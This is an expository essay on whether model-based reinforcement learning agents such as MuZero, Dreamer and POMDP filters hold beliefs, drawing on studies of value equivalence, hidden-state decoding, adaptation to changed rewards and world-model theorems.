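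Such a model can ignore the lamp. Suppose the robot in the corridor reaches its destination with probability 0.8 each time it tries, and otherwise stays where it is. It earns 10 on arrival, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In one world the lamp never changes, and in another it switches on or off at every step. The value of trying to reach the destination satisfies $v = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times v$, so it is about 9.76 in both worlds, whether the lamp is on or off. A model in which the lamp never changes therefore gives the right values in both worlds.

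The original definition can still separate the two worlds, for example with a function that gives 1 to every state in which the lamp is on and 0 to the rest. If the lamp is on now, the Bellman update of this function is $8 + 0.9 = 8.9$ when the lamp never changes and 8 when it flashes. An odd policy would separate them too, such as one that moves the robot only when the lamp is on. The robot would wait forever if the lamp stayed off, but never more than one step at a time if it flashed. For this reason, the theorem about irrelevant features in *Proper Value Equivalence* assumes that the values of the policies in $\Pi$ don't depend on those features.

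Value equivalence also allows errors about things that do matter. Grimm and colleagues trained models of a small grid of four rooms in which the agent cannot move diagonally. One of the properly value-equivalent models contained many diagonal moves, but its errors balanced out so that every policy had its true value. A courier who has never noticed the lamp is only ignorant of it, but if she thought she could cut diagonally through the grid, she would be wrong about the layout she has to navigate, and we would expect her to find out. Training only on values would never correct the model. Such errors support the sceptic better than the missing lamp does, because we expect beliefs to change when they don't fit the world, even if the misfit does no harm.

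MuZero approximates a model of this kind. With some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on its squared error in estimating the values of the policy it is following. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a less favourable analysis by Voelcker and colleagues, who found that the model with the lowest MuZero loss doesn't always have the most accurate values. The two results are compatible, because minimising an upper bound on an error doesn't necessarily minimise the error itself. So MuZero's model may differ from the real game in ways that don't affect values and in some that do, especially for policies it wasn't trained on.

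### What recurrent networks lose in training

Value equivalence concerns a model's predictions and takes the description of the present state as given. Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether networks also drop irrelevant facts from their estimates of the present state, using the recurrent Q-networks whose hidden states they had compared with exact belief states.

The experiments added either one or four irrelevant variables to the T-Maze of length 50 and to Mountain Hike. These variables have no effect on the agent's movements or rewards. Each starts at a random value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and changes at every step by another draw from that distribution. The agent receives a reading of each variable, with noise that also has variance 1. Tracking one variable is easy because, after the first few steps, the exact filter only has to move its estimate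 about 62% of the way towards each new reading.

The researchers then measured the hidden state's mutual information with the belief about the relevant variables and, separately, with the belief about the irrelevant ones. In most of the networks, the first rose during training and the second fell. In the T-Maze, for a gated recurrent unit (a common type of recurrent network), both trends continued long after the network had found the optimal policy, so training was still reorganising its memory when there was no more reward to gain.

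There were exceptions in the T-Maze. One of the five types of network kept its information about the irrelevant variable even with only one such variable, and did not learn the task well with four. The gated recurrent unit with four irrelevant variables still carried more information about them than about the maze, because four random walks contain much more information than a position in a corridor.

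These networks therefore don't represent only what earns reward. An untrained recurrent network mixes all its inputs into its hidden state, which probably explains why information about the random walks was there to begin with. But what remains of it is weak evidence that the network has beliefs about the random walks. Accurate Q-values don't depend on these variables, so a network that predicts value well doesn't need the information. It is more like a leftover from the initial mixing than something the network learned to represent.

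### What reconstruction keeps and what it misses

Dreamer's world model learns to reconstruct its camera image, so information about a lamp can enter its latent state just because the lamp is visible. Rawat explains that this training improves the model's match with observations regardless of how those observations affect the value calculation. MuZero, by contrast, is trained to predict only rewards, values and moves. On the face of it, Dreamer's latent state is a better candidate than MuZero's for a belief about the world that doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

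But learning to reconstruct images introduces a bias of its own. *R2-Dreamer* points out that large areas such as the background dominate the reconstruction error, so the model may use its capacity on them and miss a small object that the task depends on. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses something that affects reward. *R2-Dreamer* tests for this problem by shrinking the important objects in a set of simulated control tasks. In one, the target that an arm has to reach is a third of its usual size. The R2-Dreamer agent, which has no image decoder, did substantially better on these tasks than the agents it was compared with. On standard tasks it was about as good as DreamerV3 and trained 1.59 times as fast.

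A model trained to reconstruct images retains information about an object partly according to how many pixels the object fills. This criterion is independent of the agent's goals, but it is a strange standard for deciding what to believe about a room.

A model can also learn from its observations without reconstructing them. *Dreamer-CDP* compares its model with MuDreamer in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that scores agents more for unlocking new achievements than for repeating familiar ones. Dreamer-CDP learns to predict a code for the next image, while MuDreamer, an earlier Dreamer variant inspired by MuZero, learns to predict actions and values.

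| What shapes the world model, besides the KL losses | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Image reconstruction and reward (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| The next image's code and reward (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| The next image's code, with no influence from reward prediction | 12.7% |
| Actions and values (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Reward and whether the episode continues, without images or codes | 3.2% |

Training the world model to predict the next image's code, without any influence from reward prediction, produced a much better agent than training it to predict reward without the code. Most of what made the world model useful for earning reward therefore came from a training signal that did not include reward. So an engineer who cares only about performance may have good reason to build a model that represents more than the reward makes relevant.

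The comparison covers only one game, and the ranking may differ in others. MuDreamer had performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and simulated control tasks, and better with natural-scene backgrounds, which force a model that rebuilds the image to reproduce a lot of irrelevant detail. Dreamer-CDP also collected less total reward in Crafter than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7), although its achievement score was slightly higher. Predicting a learned code also gives less assurance than rebuilding the image that the world model represents idle facts, because if the code leaves out the lamp, the model can leave it out too.

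### Decoding MuZero's hidden states

MuZero's designers attached no meaning to its hidden states, but the states might still represent the game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an added decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. They used two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games.

The decoder accurately recovered the stones on the boards for positions like those the agents had met late in training. In the Atari games, most outlines matched, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. The researchers then decoded states that MuZero had predicted several moves ahead. The boards stayed clear for a few moves but were blurry by 20 moves ahead. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, particularly small moving objects, and the score displays also tended to blur.

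An object missing from these pictures may still be represented in MuZero's hidden state, because the decoder may have failed to reproduce it. The Breakout ball is missing, yet it matters more than almost anything else on the screen, and the agent could hardly have averaged 359 points without registering where it was. A ball covers so few pixels that a decoder can leave it out with little increase in error.

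The clear boards are also weak evidence that MuZero keeps irrelevant facts. Nearly every stone in Go can affect who wins, so an agent that represented only what mattered to winning would still need most of the board. The Atari score display is a better test, since the score seldom affects which move is best. But the display blurred along with the ball and the ghosts, which do affect the best move, so the blurring doesn't show that the model dropped the score because it was irrelevant.

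A more basic limitation is that Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero, and gave its errors 25 times as much weight in Atari as in the board games. The decoder's errors therefore shaped the hidden states that it was supposed to reveal. The experiment shows what MuZero's architecture can represent when training encourages this, not what ordinary MuZero represents. Testing the latter would require training a decoder on a frozen MuZero and checking whether it can recover a visible fact that has no bearing on the score.

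Training agents to reconstruct the game with a decoder did little harm to their play. These agents were slightly stronger at both board games and scored more at Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733), but a little less at Breakout (359 against 383) and Pong. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had found that adding a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more accurate without fundamentally changing what planning contributed.

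*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in MuZero without such additions, the hidden states predicted for a sequence of actions can diverge from the ones formed by observing the results. The standard loss doesn't penalise this as long as the predicted rewards, values and moves are right. The same board position can thus have two quite different representations, depending on whether MuZero has observed it or predicted it. A person uses the same concept of a lift when she sees the lift and when she expects to see it, and she notices when she was mistaken by comparing the two. MuZero can compare how good two states are, but its training doesn't ensure that it could recognise that they represent the same position.

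### The reply from limited organisms

Animals also represent mainly what matters to them. Carruthers's bees may have no interest in the distance between two nest sites, and most people couldn't say how many steps are on a staircase they climb every day. No creature has the memory to record everything. If selecting facts by their usefulness ruled out belief, it would rule out nearly all beliefs.

Limited agents can also benefit from being selective. Grimm and colleagues prove that, among the models an agent can represent, the one that best fits the observed transitions may get the important values wrong even when another would get them exactly right. In their experiments on two small grid games and on balancing a pole, agents planned better with value-equivalent models than with models fitted to the transitions, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* calls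 representing the world in all its complexity "a hopeless endeavor". An animal, too, would probably survive longer if its brain devoted more effort to predators than to irrelevant objects such as lamps.

The reply succeeds against the claim that a belief cannot exist because of a need. Someone may learn where the bakery is only because she likes bread, but her belief that it is on Mill Street is true or false however hungry she is. The reply works less well for the model with diagonal moves, because there the reward determines which errors get corrected as well as which facts the model includes. The shopper's belief would be like that model only if she could place the bakery on any street that was an equally long walk away.

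One explanation of the difference is that people have many needs, and a mistake that doesn't matter for one need matters for another. Suppose that turning left at a junction takes the robot to the lift with probability 0.5, to the stairs with probability 0.3 and to a storeroom with probability 0.2. For deliveries, the lift is worth 10, the stairs 5 and the storeroom nothing, so turning left has an expected value of 6.5. Many false models give the same value. But if the robot also has to recharge, and the only charger is in the storeroom, then for recharging the storeroom is worth 10 and the other places are worth nothing.

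| Model | Lift | Stairs | Storeroom | Expected value for deliveries | Expected value for recharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| False, never the stairs | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| False, never the storeroom | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |

All three models are equally good for deliveries, but only the true probabilities give the right answer for both purposes, so a robot that needs both must be right about where the turning leads. Doubling the reward for deliveries would not have had this effect. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ puts no new constraint on the model, so a further need can constrain the model only if it differs from every such sum.

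Rats need food, water, salt, warmth and safety, and each need requires different information from the same map. The thirsty rats in Dolan and Dayan's review remembered which lever gave sodium and used this knowledge once they ran short of salt. A learner that kept only what served its current need would have had no reason to record the sodium. But rats do sometimes need salt, so the example doesn't show that they keep facts that serve no need.

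MuZero has one reward in each game, but a single reward can make many things relevant. Winning at Go depends on nearly everything on the board, while winning at Pong depends on a ball and two paddles. Grimm and colleagues note that MuZero, unlike the similar algorithms they compare it with, trains on many policies and many functions, which may come close to covering what planning in a complex environment requires. But all these functions derive from a single reward, so they don't cover a lamp that has no effect on the score. Dreamer 4 is better placed to represent such a lamp, because its world model learned to predict video before it was used for any of its 20 tasks.

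On this view, beliefs about the world differ only in degree from estimates tied to a task. A model that gives the right answer for every policy and every function must be a perfect model of the environment, so being right "whatever one wants" is the limit that a model approaches as it serves more varied wants. People are far from that limit, but much closer to it than the tiger agent. The view also gives a reasonable meaning to "general" in HOT-3, although it doesn't specify how many needs a representation must serve to count as a belief.

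Curiosity is an unusual need because almost any fact can satisfy it. The courier may have noticed the flickering lamp just because it was odd. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes Dreamer agents with something comparable, an exploration policy that pursues an internally generated reward. A separate policy learns the task, and the task's reward doesn't influence the world model during exploration. What these agents encounter still depends on their exploration policy, but something like the lamp can be worth predicting even if it doesn't help with a delivery.

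## Whether what agents learn can serve new goals

A fact that an agent learns before it needs it is of little use unless the agent can act on it later. We can test for this kind of generality using behaviour alone, by letting an agent learn one task, changing the goal or a single fact about the world, and seeing whether it acts well without learning everything again. For example, a delivery robot that knows its building should be able to fetch something from the storeroom the first time anyone asks. If it can't, the failure is ambiguous, because the robot may have forgotten where the storeroom is, or it may have the information but be unable to use it for this purpose.

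### One changed reward

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) tested artificial agents in this way in *The LoCA Regret*, borrowing from experiments that detect model-based behaviour in people and rodents. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". Episodes in their environments can end in two places, T1 and T2, which are far apart. At first the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2. Later the reward at T1 drops to 1, and nothing else changes.

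Their simplest environment is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97. At that rate, a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps. So from almost every square, the best policy is to head for T1 before the change and T2 after it.

After the agent has mastered the original task, it learns about the change only near T1. It starts every episode there, behind a one-way passage, so it can only reach T1 and collect a reward of 1. The researchers then put it back in the middle of the map. If it can combine the new reward with what it knew about the rest of the grid, it should go straight to T2. An agent that has stored only the values of moves has learned nothing new about the middle squares, so it walks to T1 as before. The test resembles reward devaluation in rats.

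The score, called regret, measures how much more training the agent needs before it reliably reaches T2. An ideal agent scores 0.

| Agent | Environment | Regret, in thousands of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, recalculating the value of every square | Grid | 0 |
| One-step model, recalculating only the current square | Grid | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts two steps ahead | Grid | 24.9 |
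| Model that predicts five steps ahead | Grid | 34.8 |
| Sarsa, a model-free method | Grid | 14.9 |
| Sarsa | Mountain Car | 7.3 |
| MuZero, with its best settings | Mountain Car | 2.2 |

The models that predict several steps ahead did worse than having no model. Such a model takes the current square and one action, and predicts where the agent will be two or five steps later. That depends on what the agent does in between, and the model was trained while the agent was heading for T1, so its predictions have the old goal built in. A one-step model doesn't have this problem, because where a single move leads doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

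Mountain Car is a standard problem of getting a cart with a weak engine up a hill. In this version, T1 is at the top, and T2 is reached by coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero did much better than Sarsa but still fell short of the ideal score. One likely reason is its limited search depth. Reaching T1 or T2 takes about 80 to 120 steps. Each simulation adds one state to MuZero's search tree, so with 50 simulations it can search at most 50 steps ahead and must rely on learned values for the rest. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that MuZero updates those values only from states it visits. During the local training it visits only states near T1, so its values elsewhere may still reflect the old reward.

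### MuZero's model away from familiar moves

MuZero would also need a model that is accurate about the moves a new goal requires. To find out how far its accuracy extends, He and colleagues trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards $r$ that it would really bring with the rewards $u$ that MuZero's model predicted:

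$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|$$

MuZero's predictions for the policy that had collected its training data were almost perfect one or two steps ahead. Errors grew with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps it was trained to predict. The model is therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

The researchers then evaluated all 256 sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four actions in the other tasks. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate about the better policies the agent learned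 later, so a deeper search with an early model wouldn't necessarily have found those policies.

MuZero's search normally uses a learned policy to pick out promising moves, along with a value network. To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random sequences of moves played out inside the model. They ran the search with and without the policy.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
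|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Search without the policy's suggestions | Some success, but far less than with a perfect model | Failed completely | Failed completely |
| Search with the suggestions, compared with the policy alone | Better, given enough simulations | Better, given enough simulations | No better |

The policy's suggestions save time, as they do in AlphaZero, but they also keep the search among moves that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors were smaller on the sequences that MuZero explored with the suggestions than on those it explored without them. The model, He and colleagues speculate, contributes mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, and much less by letting it discover new ones.

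This makes MuZero's model harder to reuse, because a new goal usually requires moves that had no point under the old one, and MuZero's predictions are worst for those moves. The experiments also kept the original rewards, the only ones the model has learned to predict, so a real change of goal would be harder. However, the three tasks are narrow, and the agents weren't trained to reconstruct observations. He and colleagues suggest that such training might help a model generalise when data are scarce, so their results can't be assumed to hold for Dreamer, which is trained that way.

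### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed, and how researchers fixed them

Wan and colleagues simplified the local-change test. They start the agent at points all over the environment and check only whether its average return is close to the best possible, both before and after the change. They first compared three simple model-based learners in a grid. All three did equally well on the original task, but only one adapted to the change. The other two took in only part of it, and mostly went back and forth and collected nothing. They did worse than Sarsa, which missed the change altogether and kept walking to T1 for the reduced reward of 1.

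PlaNet and DreamerV2 had to steer a two-jointed arm to one of two targets, using only camera images. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward at T1 fell. Both train their world models on random samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past observations, actions and rewards. When the agents kept the whole buffer, they failed to adapt because thousands of old records showing a reward of 4 at T1 interfered with learning from the new ones. Emptying the buffer at the moment of change let them learn the new reward at T1, but their predictions for the rest of the environment became badly wrong. Neural networks are prone to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, because training on new examples changes the same weights that encode the old ones.

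Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found the same dilemma in DreamerV2's reward predictions. With a large replay buffer, the model predicted about 2.5 at T1 when the true reward was 1. With a small one, it got T1 right but no longer predicted the reward at T2 correctly. A person who learns that a shop has cut its payment for an empty bottle from 4 to 1 would expect 1 rather than 2.5.

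They solved this by having the agent forget selectively. During early random exploration, the agent learns which states are only a few actions apart. Later, when it stores a new experience and the buffer has reached its limit for experiences from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of those and keeps the rest. With this change, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return after the reward fell. DreamerV2 also succeeded in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes.

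The researchers adjusted which experiences DreamerV2 kept, but not how it learned from imagined sequences. Once the world model was right about both T1 and T2, training in imagination was enough to redirect the actor from places it hadn't visited since the change. DreamerV2 could therefore use a new fact together with many old ones, and it originally failed because its standard replay buffer stopped it from having both at once. MuZero's difficulty seems to lie partly in planning as well. This partly weakens the case for MuZero as the better candidate for belief because it searches before it acts. Dreamer doesn't search, but its training can spread the consequences of a new fact to distant states. The comparison is loose, since the two agents faced different tasks and only Dreamer got the improved buffer.

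Selective forgetting has only worked in small environments so far. Reaching a target with the arm takes about 25 actions, exploration is easy, and only the reward changes. If the layout changed too, the agent would have to relearn which states are close together.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the world model instead. In the simplest version, each part of the environment has its own model and store of experience. When a reward looks unfamiliar, the agent identifies the model responsible, discards its outdated data and retrains only that model. They report that the method lets PlaNet and Dreamer adapt, and they add harder tests in which rewards are noisy or the ground near T1 becomes slippery. However, the agent groups states by how similar their rewards are. That suits a test in which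 one reward changes, but it organises the agent's knowledge around the original task, so the groups may be a poor fit for a new goal that depends on other features of the states.

### Tests of newer agents

These results are about agents from 2018 to 2020. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 review, still draws on them in concluding that learning a model and searching with it do not by themselves show that an agent can revise selectively. DreamerV3 and its relatives have faced other kinds of change.

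In *Mars* (2024), DreamerV3 learned to play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and was then placed in worlds that broke some of its rules. Its average reward fell from 11.5 in ordinary Crafter to 5.3 when the terrain was different, 3.0 when achievements had different prerequisites, and 1.2 when terrain, survival rules and prerequisites all changed together. These drops show that its skill depended heavily on the rules it had trained under. DreamerV3 may still have had knowledge worth reusing, since a person would also do badly at first in a world with unfamiliar rules.

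In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated walker walk, then doubled gravity and let the agent continue learning. With its old experience still in the buffer, the agent never recovered, averaging a return of 256 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change. When it discarded all but the most recent experience and kept its learned networks, it averaged 459 over the same period. Restarting the dynamics model from scratch gave 441 in the end but first caused a sharp drop, so the old model still contained something useful. When gravity rose by only half, keeping the old data worked better, with the agent recovering to about 900, compared with about 716 when it discarded that data. DreamerV3 therefore still has the problem that Wan and colleagues found in DreamerV2, at least for large changes, though Yang tested only one task with three runs per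 condition.

World-model agents can also adapt outside simulation. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent driving a small model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulator to the real car, and about 10,000 to adapt to a further change in how the car handled. The smaller change took less relearning, as one would expect if the agent reuses what it knows, but needing 10,000 steps is very different from acting on a new fact immediately. The researchers left changes of reward, such as teaching the car to drift, to future work.

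*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changes the goal by giving simulated runners and hoppers a new target speed. Plain Dreamer struggles, while versions that receive or infer information about the current task adapt. Plain Dreamer struggles partly because it can lack information that a person would also need. If nothing it observes indicates the target speed, the same movement sometimes earns a high reward and sometimes a low one, and plain Dreamer has no variable to explain the difference.

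### Agents prepared for many goals

The most promising way to make a model reusable is to keep any single goal from shaping it. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) notes that Dreamer works well with intrinsic rewards such as Plan2Explore's, which sends the agent to situations where its predictions of what will happen disagree. The agent can then gather experience before it has a task. This would address the weakness He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose data come mostly from moves that served one purpose. Once the agent has a task, it needs to learn what earns reward and how to get it, but it already has a model of where its actions lead.

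In Dreamer 4, a single frozen world model served all 20 Minecraft tasks, which is strong evidence of reuse in a much richer world than a grid with two exits. But what the world model had learned was more general than the agent's ability to act on it. The agent had learned to predict rewards for those 20 tasks from labelled recordings, and it could not take up a new goal from a description alone, even if the world model already contained everything the goal required.

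Some agents can reuse what they have learned without relearning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that several recent agents can pursue goals they never trained on when given them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* cites Schema Networks, which represent a game as objects and causes and can play altered versions of Breakout without further learning. This suggests that structure helps, as the generality constraint predicts, because an agent that represents the ball, the paddle and the bricks separately can recombine those representations when a designer moves the paddle.

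### What success at many goals implies

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent good enough at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers gave it one. The question so far has been the converse, whether an agent with a world model can serve new goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state fully, receives a goal as input, and chooses its actions deterministically based on everything that has happened so far.

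A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues require the agent's chance of success to stay within some fraction of the best possible chance. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$,

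$$P(\text{success}\mid \pi,\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid \pi',\psi)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. From the choices of any such agent, one can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

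$$|\hat{P}-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In this method, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and watches which alternative it pursues. Suppose that turning left at a junction takes the delivery robot to the stairs with probability 0.3. The observer asks it to turn left there ten times and reach the stairs either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and to signal its choice with its first action. When $r$ is 2, the chances of success are 0.38 for "at most two" and 0.62 for "more than two", so the second is the better choice. When $r$ is 3, the chances are 0.65 for "at most three" and 0.35 for "more than three", so the first is better. The observer sees the robot switch at three out of ten and concludes that the probability is about 0.3, without ever seeing it turn left.

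A less capable robot gives a less exact answer. If $\delta$ is 0.4, it may pick "at most two" when $r$ is 2, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It may then switch one step too early, and the observer would estimate 0.2. Longer goals make up for this, as the bound shows for a true probability of 0.3:

| Maximum shortfall $\delta$ | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
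| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy must still encode fairly accurate transition probabilities if it keeps up that rate on goals with a thousand parts. But an imperfect agent needn't know about events that hardly ever happen. If a transition has probability 0.001 and the agent succeeds 90% as often as the best policy on goals with 100 parts, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

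The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be achieved by the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it. A robot that turns left to reach the stairs might do so because left works 30% of the time and right works 20%, or because left works 90% of the time and right never does. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such immediate goals put no useful limit on any transition probability. The theorem also does not cover an agent with only one goal, however far ahead it looks, so it does not apply to a recurrent Q-network trained on Pong or to MuZero playing Go.

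In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with goal depth $n$ at about the theorem's rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The result therefore seems to hold for agents that do well on most goals, at least in an environment this small.

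The theorem supports the idea that generality comes from serving many different needs. An agent that could reliably achieve goals involving the corridor lamp would have to represent how the lamp behaves. But Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They do not claim that the agent plans with that model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract the probability of reaching the stairs from it, just as one can read 0.97 into the tiger counter, even though no part of the table makes predictions.

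The table would still pass every behavioural test of reuse within its range. Someone who follows Ramsey might accept it as a strange kind of map, but someone who thinks planning is what makes something a belief would not. The objection is much weaker for agents that could exist. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no real agent could store an answer to each, so it would have to work the answers out from something more compact. The proof doesn't depend on this practical argument.

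An agent can also succeed at every goal without knowing some facts about its environment. Suppose the lamp and the lift's display always go out at the same moment. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan for any goal in the building without knowing which failure causes the other. But it will need to know if an electrician rewires the lamp. The researchers combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal.

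### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes full observability, so the agent doesn't need a belief state. It can see which state it is in, and a belief state would always assign that state a probability of 1. The theorem recovers the transition function $T$, which describes how the world works, but not the belief state $b$, which represents the current situation. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

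In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random. The shortfall $\delta$ must now be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between two alternatives would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, yet nothing could be inferred from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents that see the full state, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

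The details of this proof suggest that general agents in partly hidden worlds do not need belief states. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually pass through every state as often as the goal requires. After the agent's first choice, moving at random is therefore an optimal policy. The agent has to know the transition probability to choose the easier alternative, but it never needs to know where it is. It can even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has done so, because the goal refers to the true states, not to the agent's observations. If the goals referred to observations instead, the result would no longer hold in general. For example, where every state looks the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

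Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick. Most problems for which engineers use belief states penalize delays or failed attempts. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens doors at random will eventually find the safe one, but half the time it will find the tiger first. To do better, it has to keep track of what it has heard, and neither theorem specifies what form that record must take.

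## Whether agents can revise their model and discount unreliable evidence

The tiger agent updates its estimate of the tiger's location after every sound, but it always assumes that what it hears is right 85% of the time, however often it opens the wrong door. Either the estimate or the assumption might count as a belief. The estimate is like a courier's belief that she is on the fourth floor, and the assumption is like her belief that the left-hand corridor leads to the lift.

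The exact planner's estimate of its situation is the belief state $b$, and its standing model of the world consists of $T$ and $O$. In Dreamer and MuZero, the estimate is the latent state, and the network weights hold the standing model. Engineers usually freeze those weights after training. A delivery robot with frozen weights can find out that it has reached the seventh floor, but if the lift stops serving that floor, the robot can account for the change only if it can represent it as part of its situation.

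This matters for HOT-3, which requires a strong disposition to update beliefs. A frozen standing model has no such disposition. Training does revise the model, but slowly and with little distinction between reliable and unreliable evidence. For example, outdated records prevented DreamerV2 from learning that a reward had dropped.

### Possibilities the filter leaves out

The state estimate can change much more quickly, but only within limits. A filter calculates each new probability by multiplying and adding old ones, so a state that starts with probability zero stays there if the agent cannot reach it from any other state. The filter assigns no probability at all, not even zero, to a state that the engineer never listed.

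Suppose there is no tiger, and a faulty pipe makes noises that come equally often from either side. The agent considers only "left" and "right", and each sound multiplies the odds by 5.7 in favor of the side it comes from. If the agent just keeps listening, then after 100 sounds there is about a 76% chance that one side leads by at least four. The filter turns a lead that large into odds of more than 1,000 to 1, so the agent would be almost certain which side the tiger is on, even though there is no tiger.

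Statisticians know this problem well. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how someone who applies Bayes' rule to two equally bad hypotheses can become strongly convinced that one is better. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) says the probabilities may alternate between such hypotheses forever, and argues that people have to check their models by means other than Bayesian updating.

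The tiger agent already computes what it would need for such a check, because the denominator of the filter is the probability it gave the latest observation. If listening were 85% accurate, the chance of 100 sounds splitting evenly between the doors would be less than one in a trillion. But the filter uses the denominator only for rescaling, whereas a person who heard the same sounds would probably start to wonder whether they came from the pipes.

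### Adding the agent's hearing to the hidden state

An engineer can widen the set of possibilities by treating unknown facts about the world as part of the hidden state. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) explains the basic step of pairing the ordinary state with an unknown quantity that never changes. The result is still a POMDP, so the same filter works.

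Suppose that the agent's hearing is either 85% accurate or useless, meaning 50% accurate, with equal odds. There are now four combined states, each with a probability of 0.25 at the start. After two sounds from the left, their relative weights are:

- tiger on the left, good hearing: $0.85^2 = 0.7225$
- tiger on the right, good hearing: $0.15^2 = 0.0225$
- tiger on the left, useless hearing: $0.5^2 = 0.25$
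- tiger on the right, useless hearing: $0.5^2 = 0.25$

The weights add up to 1.245. The two weights for "left" add up to 0.9725, so the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.9725/1.245, or about 0.78. An agent that assumes its hearing is good would put that probability at 0.97. The two weights for good hearing add up to 0.745, so the probability of good hearing has risen from 0.50 to 0.60.

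| Sounds heard | Tiger on the left, if hearing is known to be good | Tiger on the left, if hearing is unknown | Good hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| one from the left | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| two from the left | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| one from each side | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
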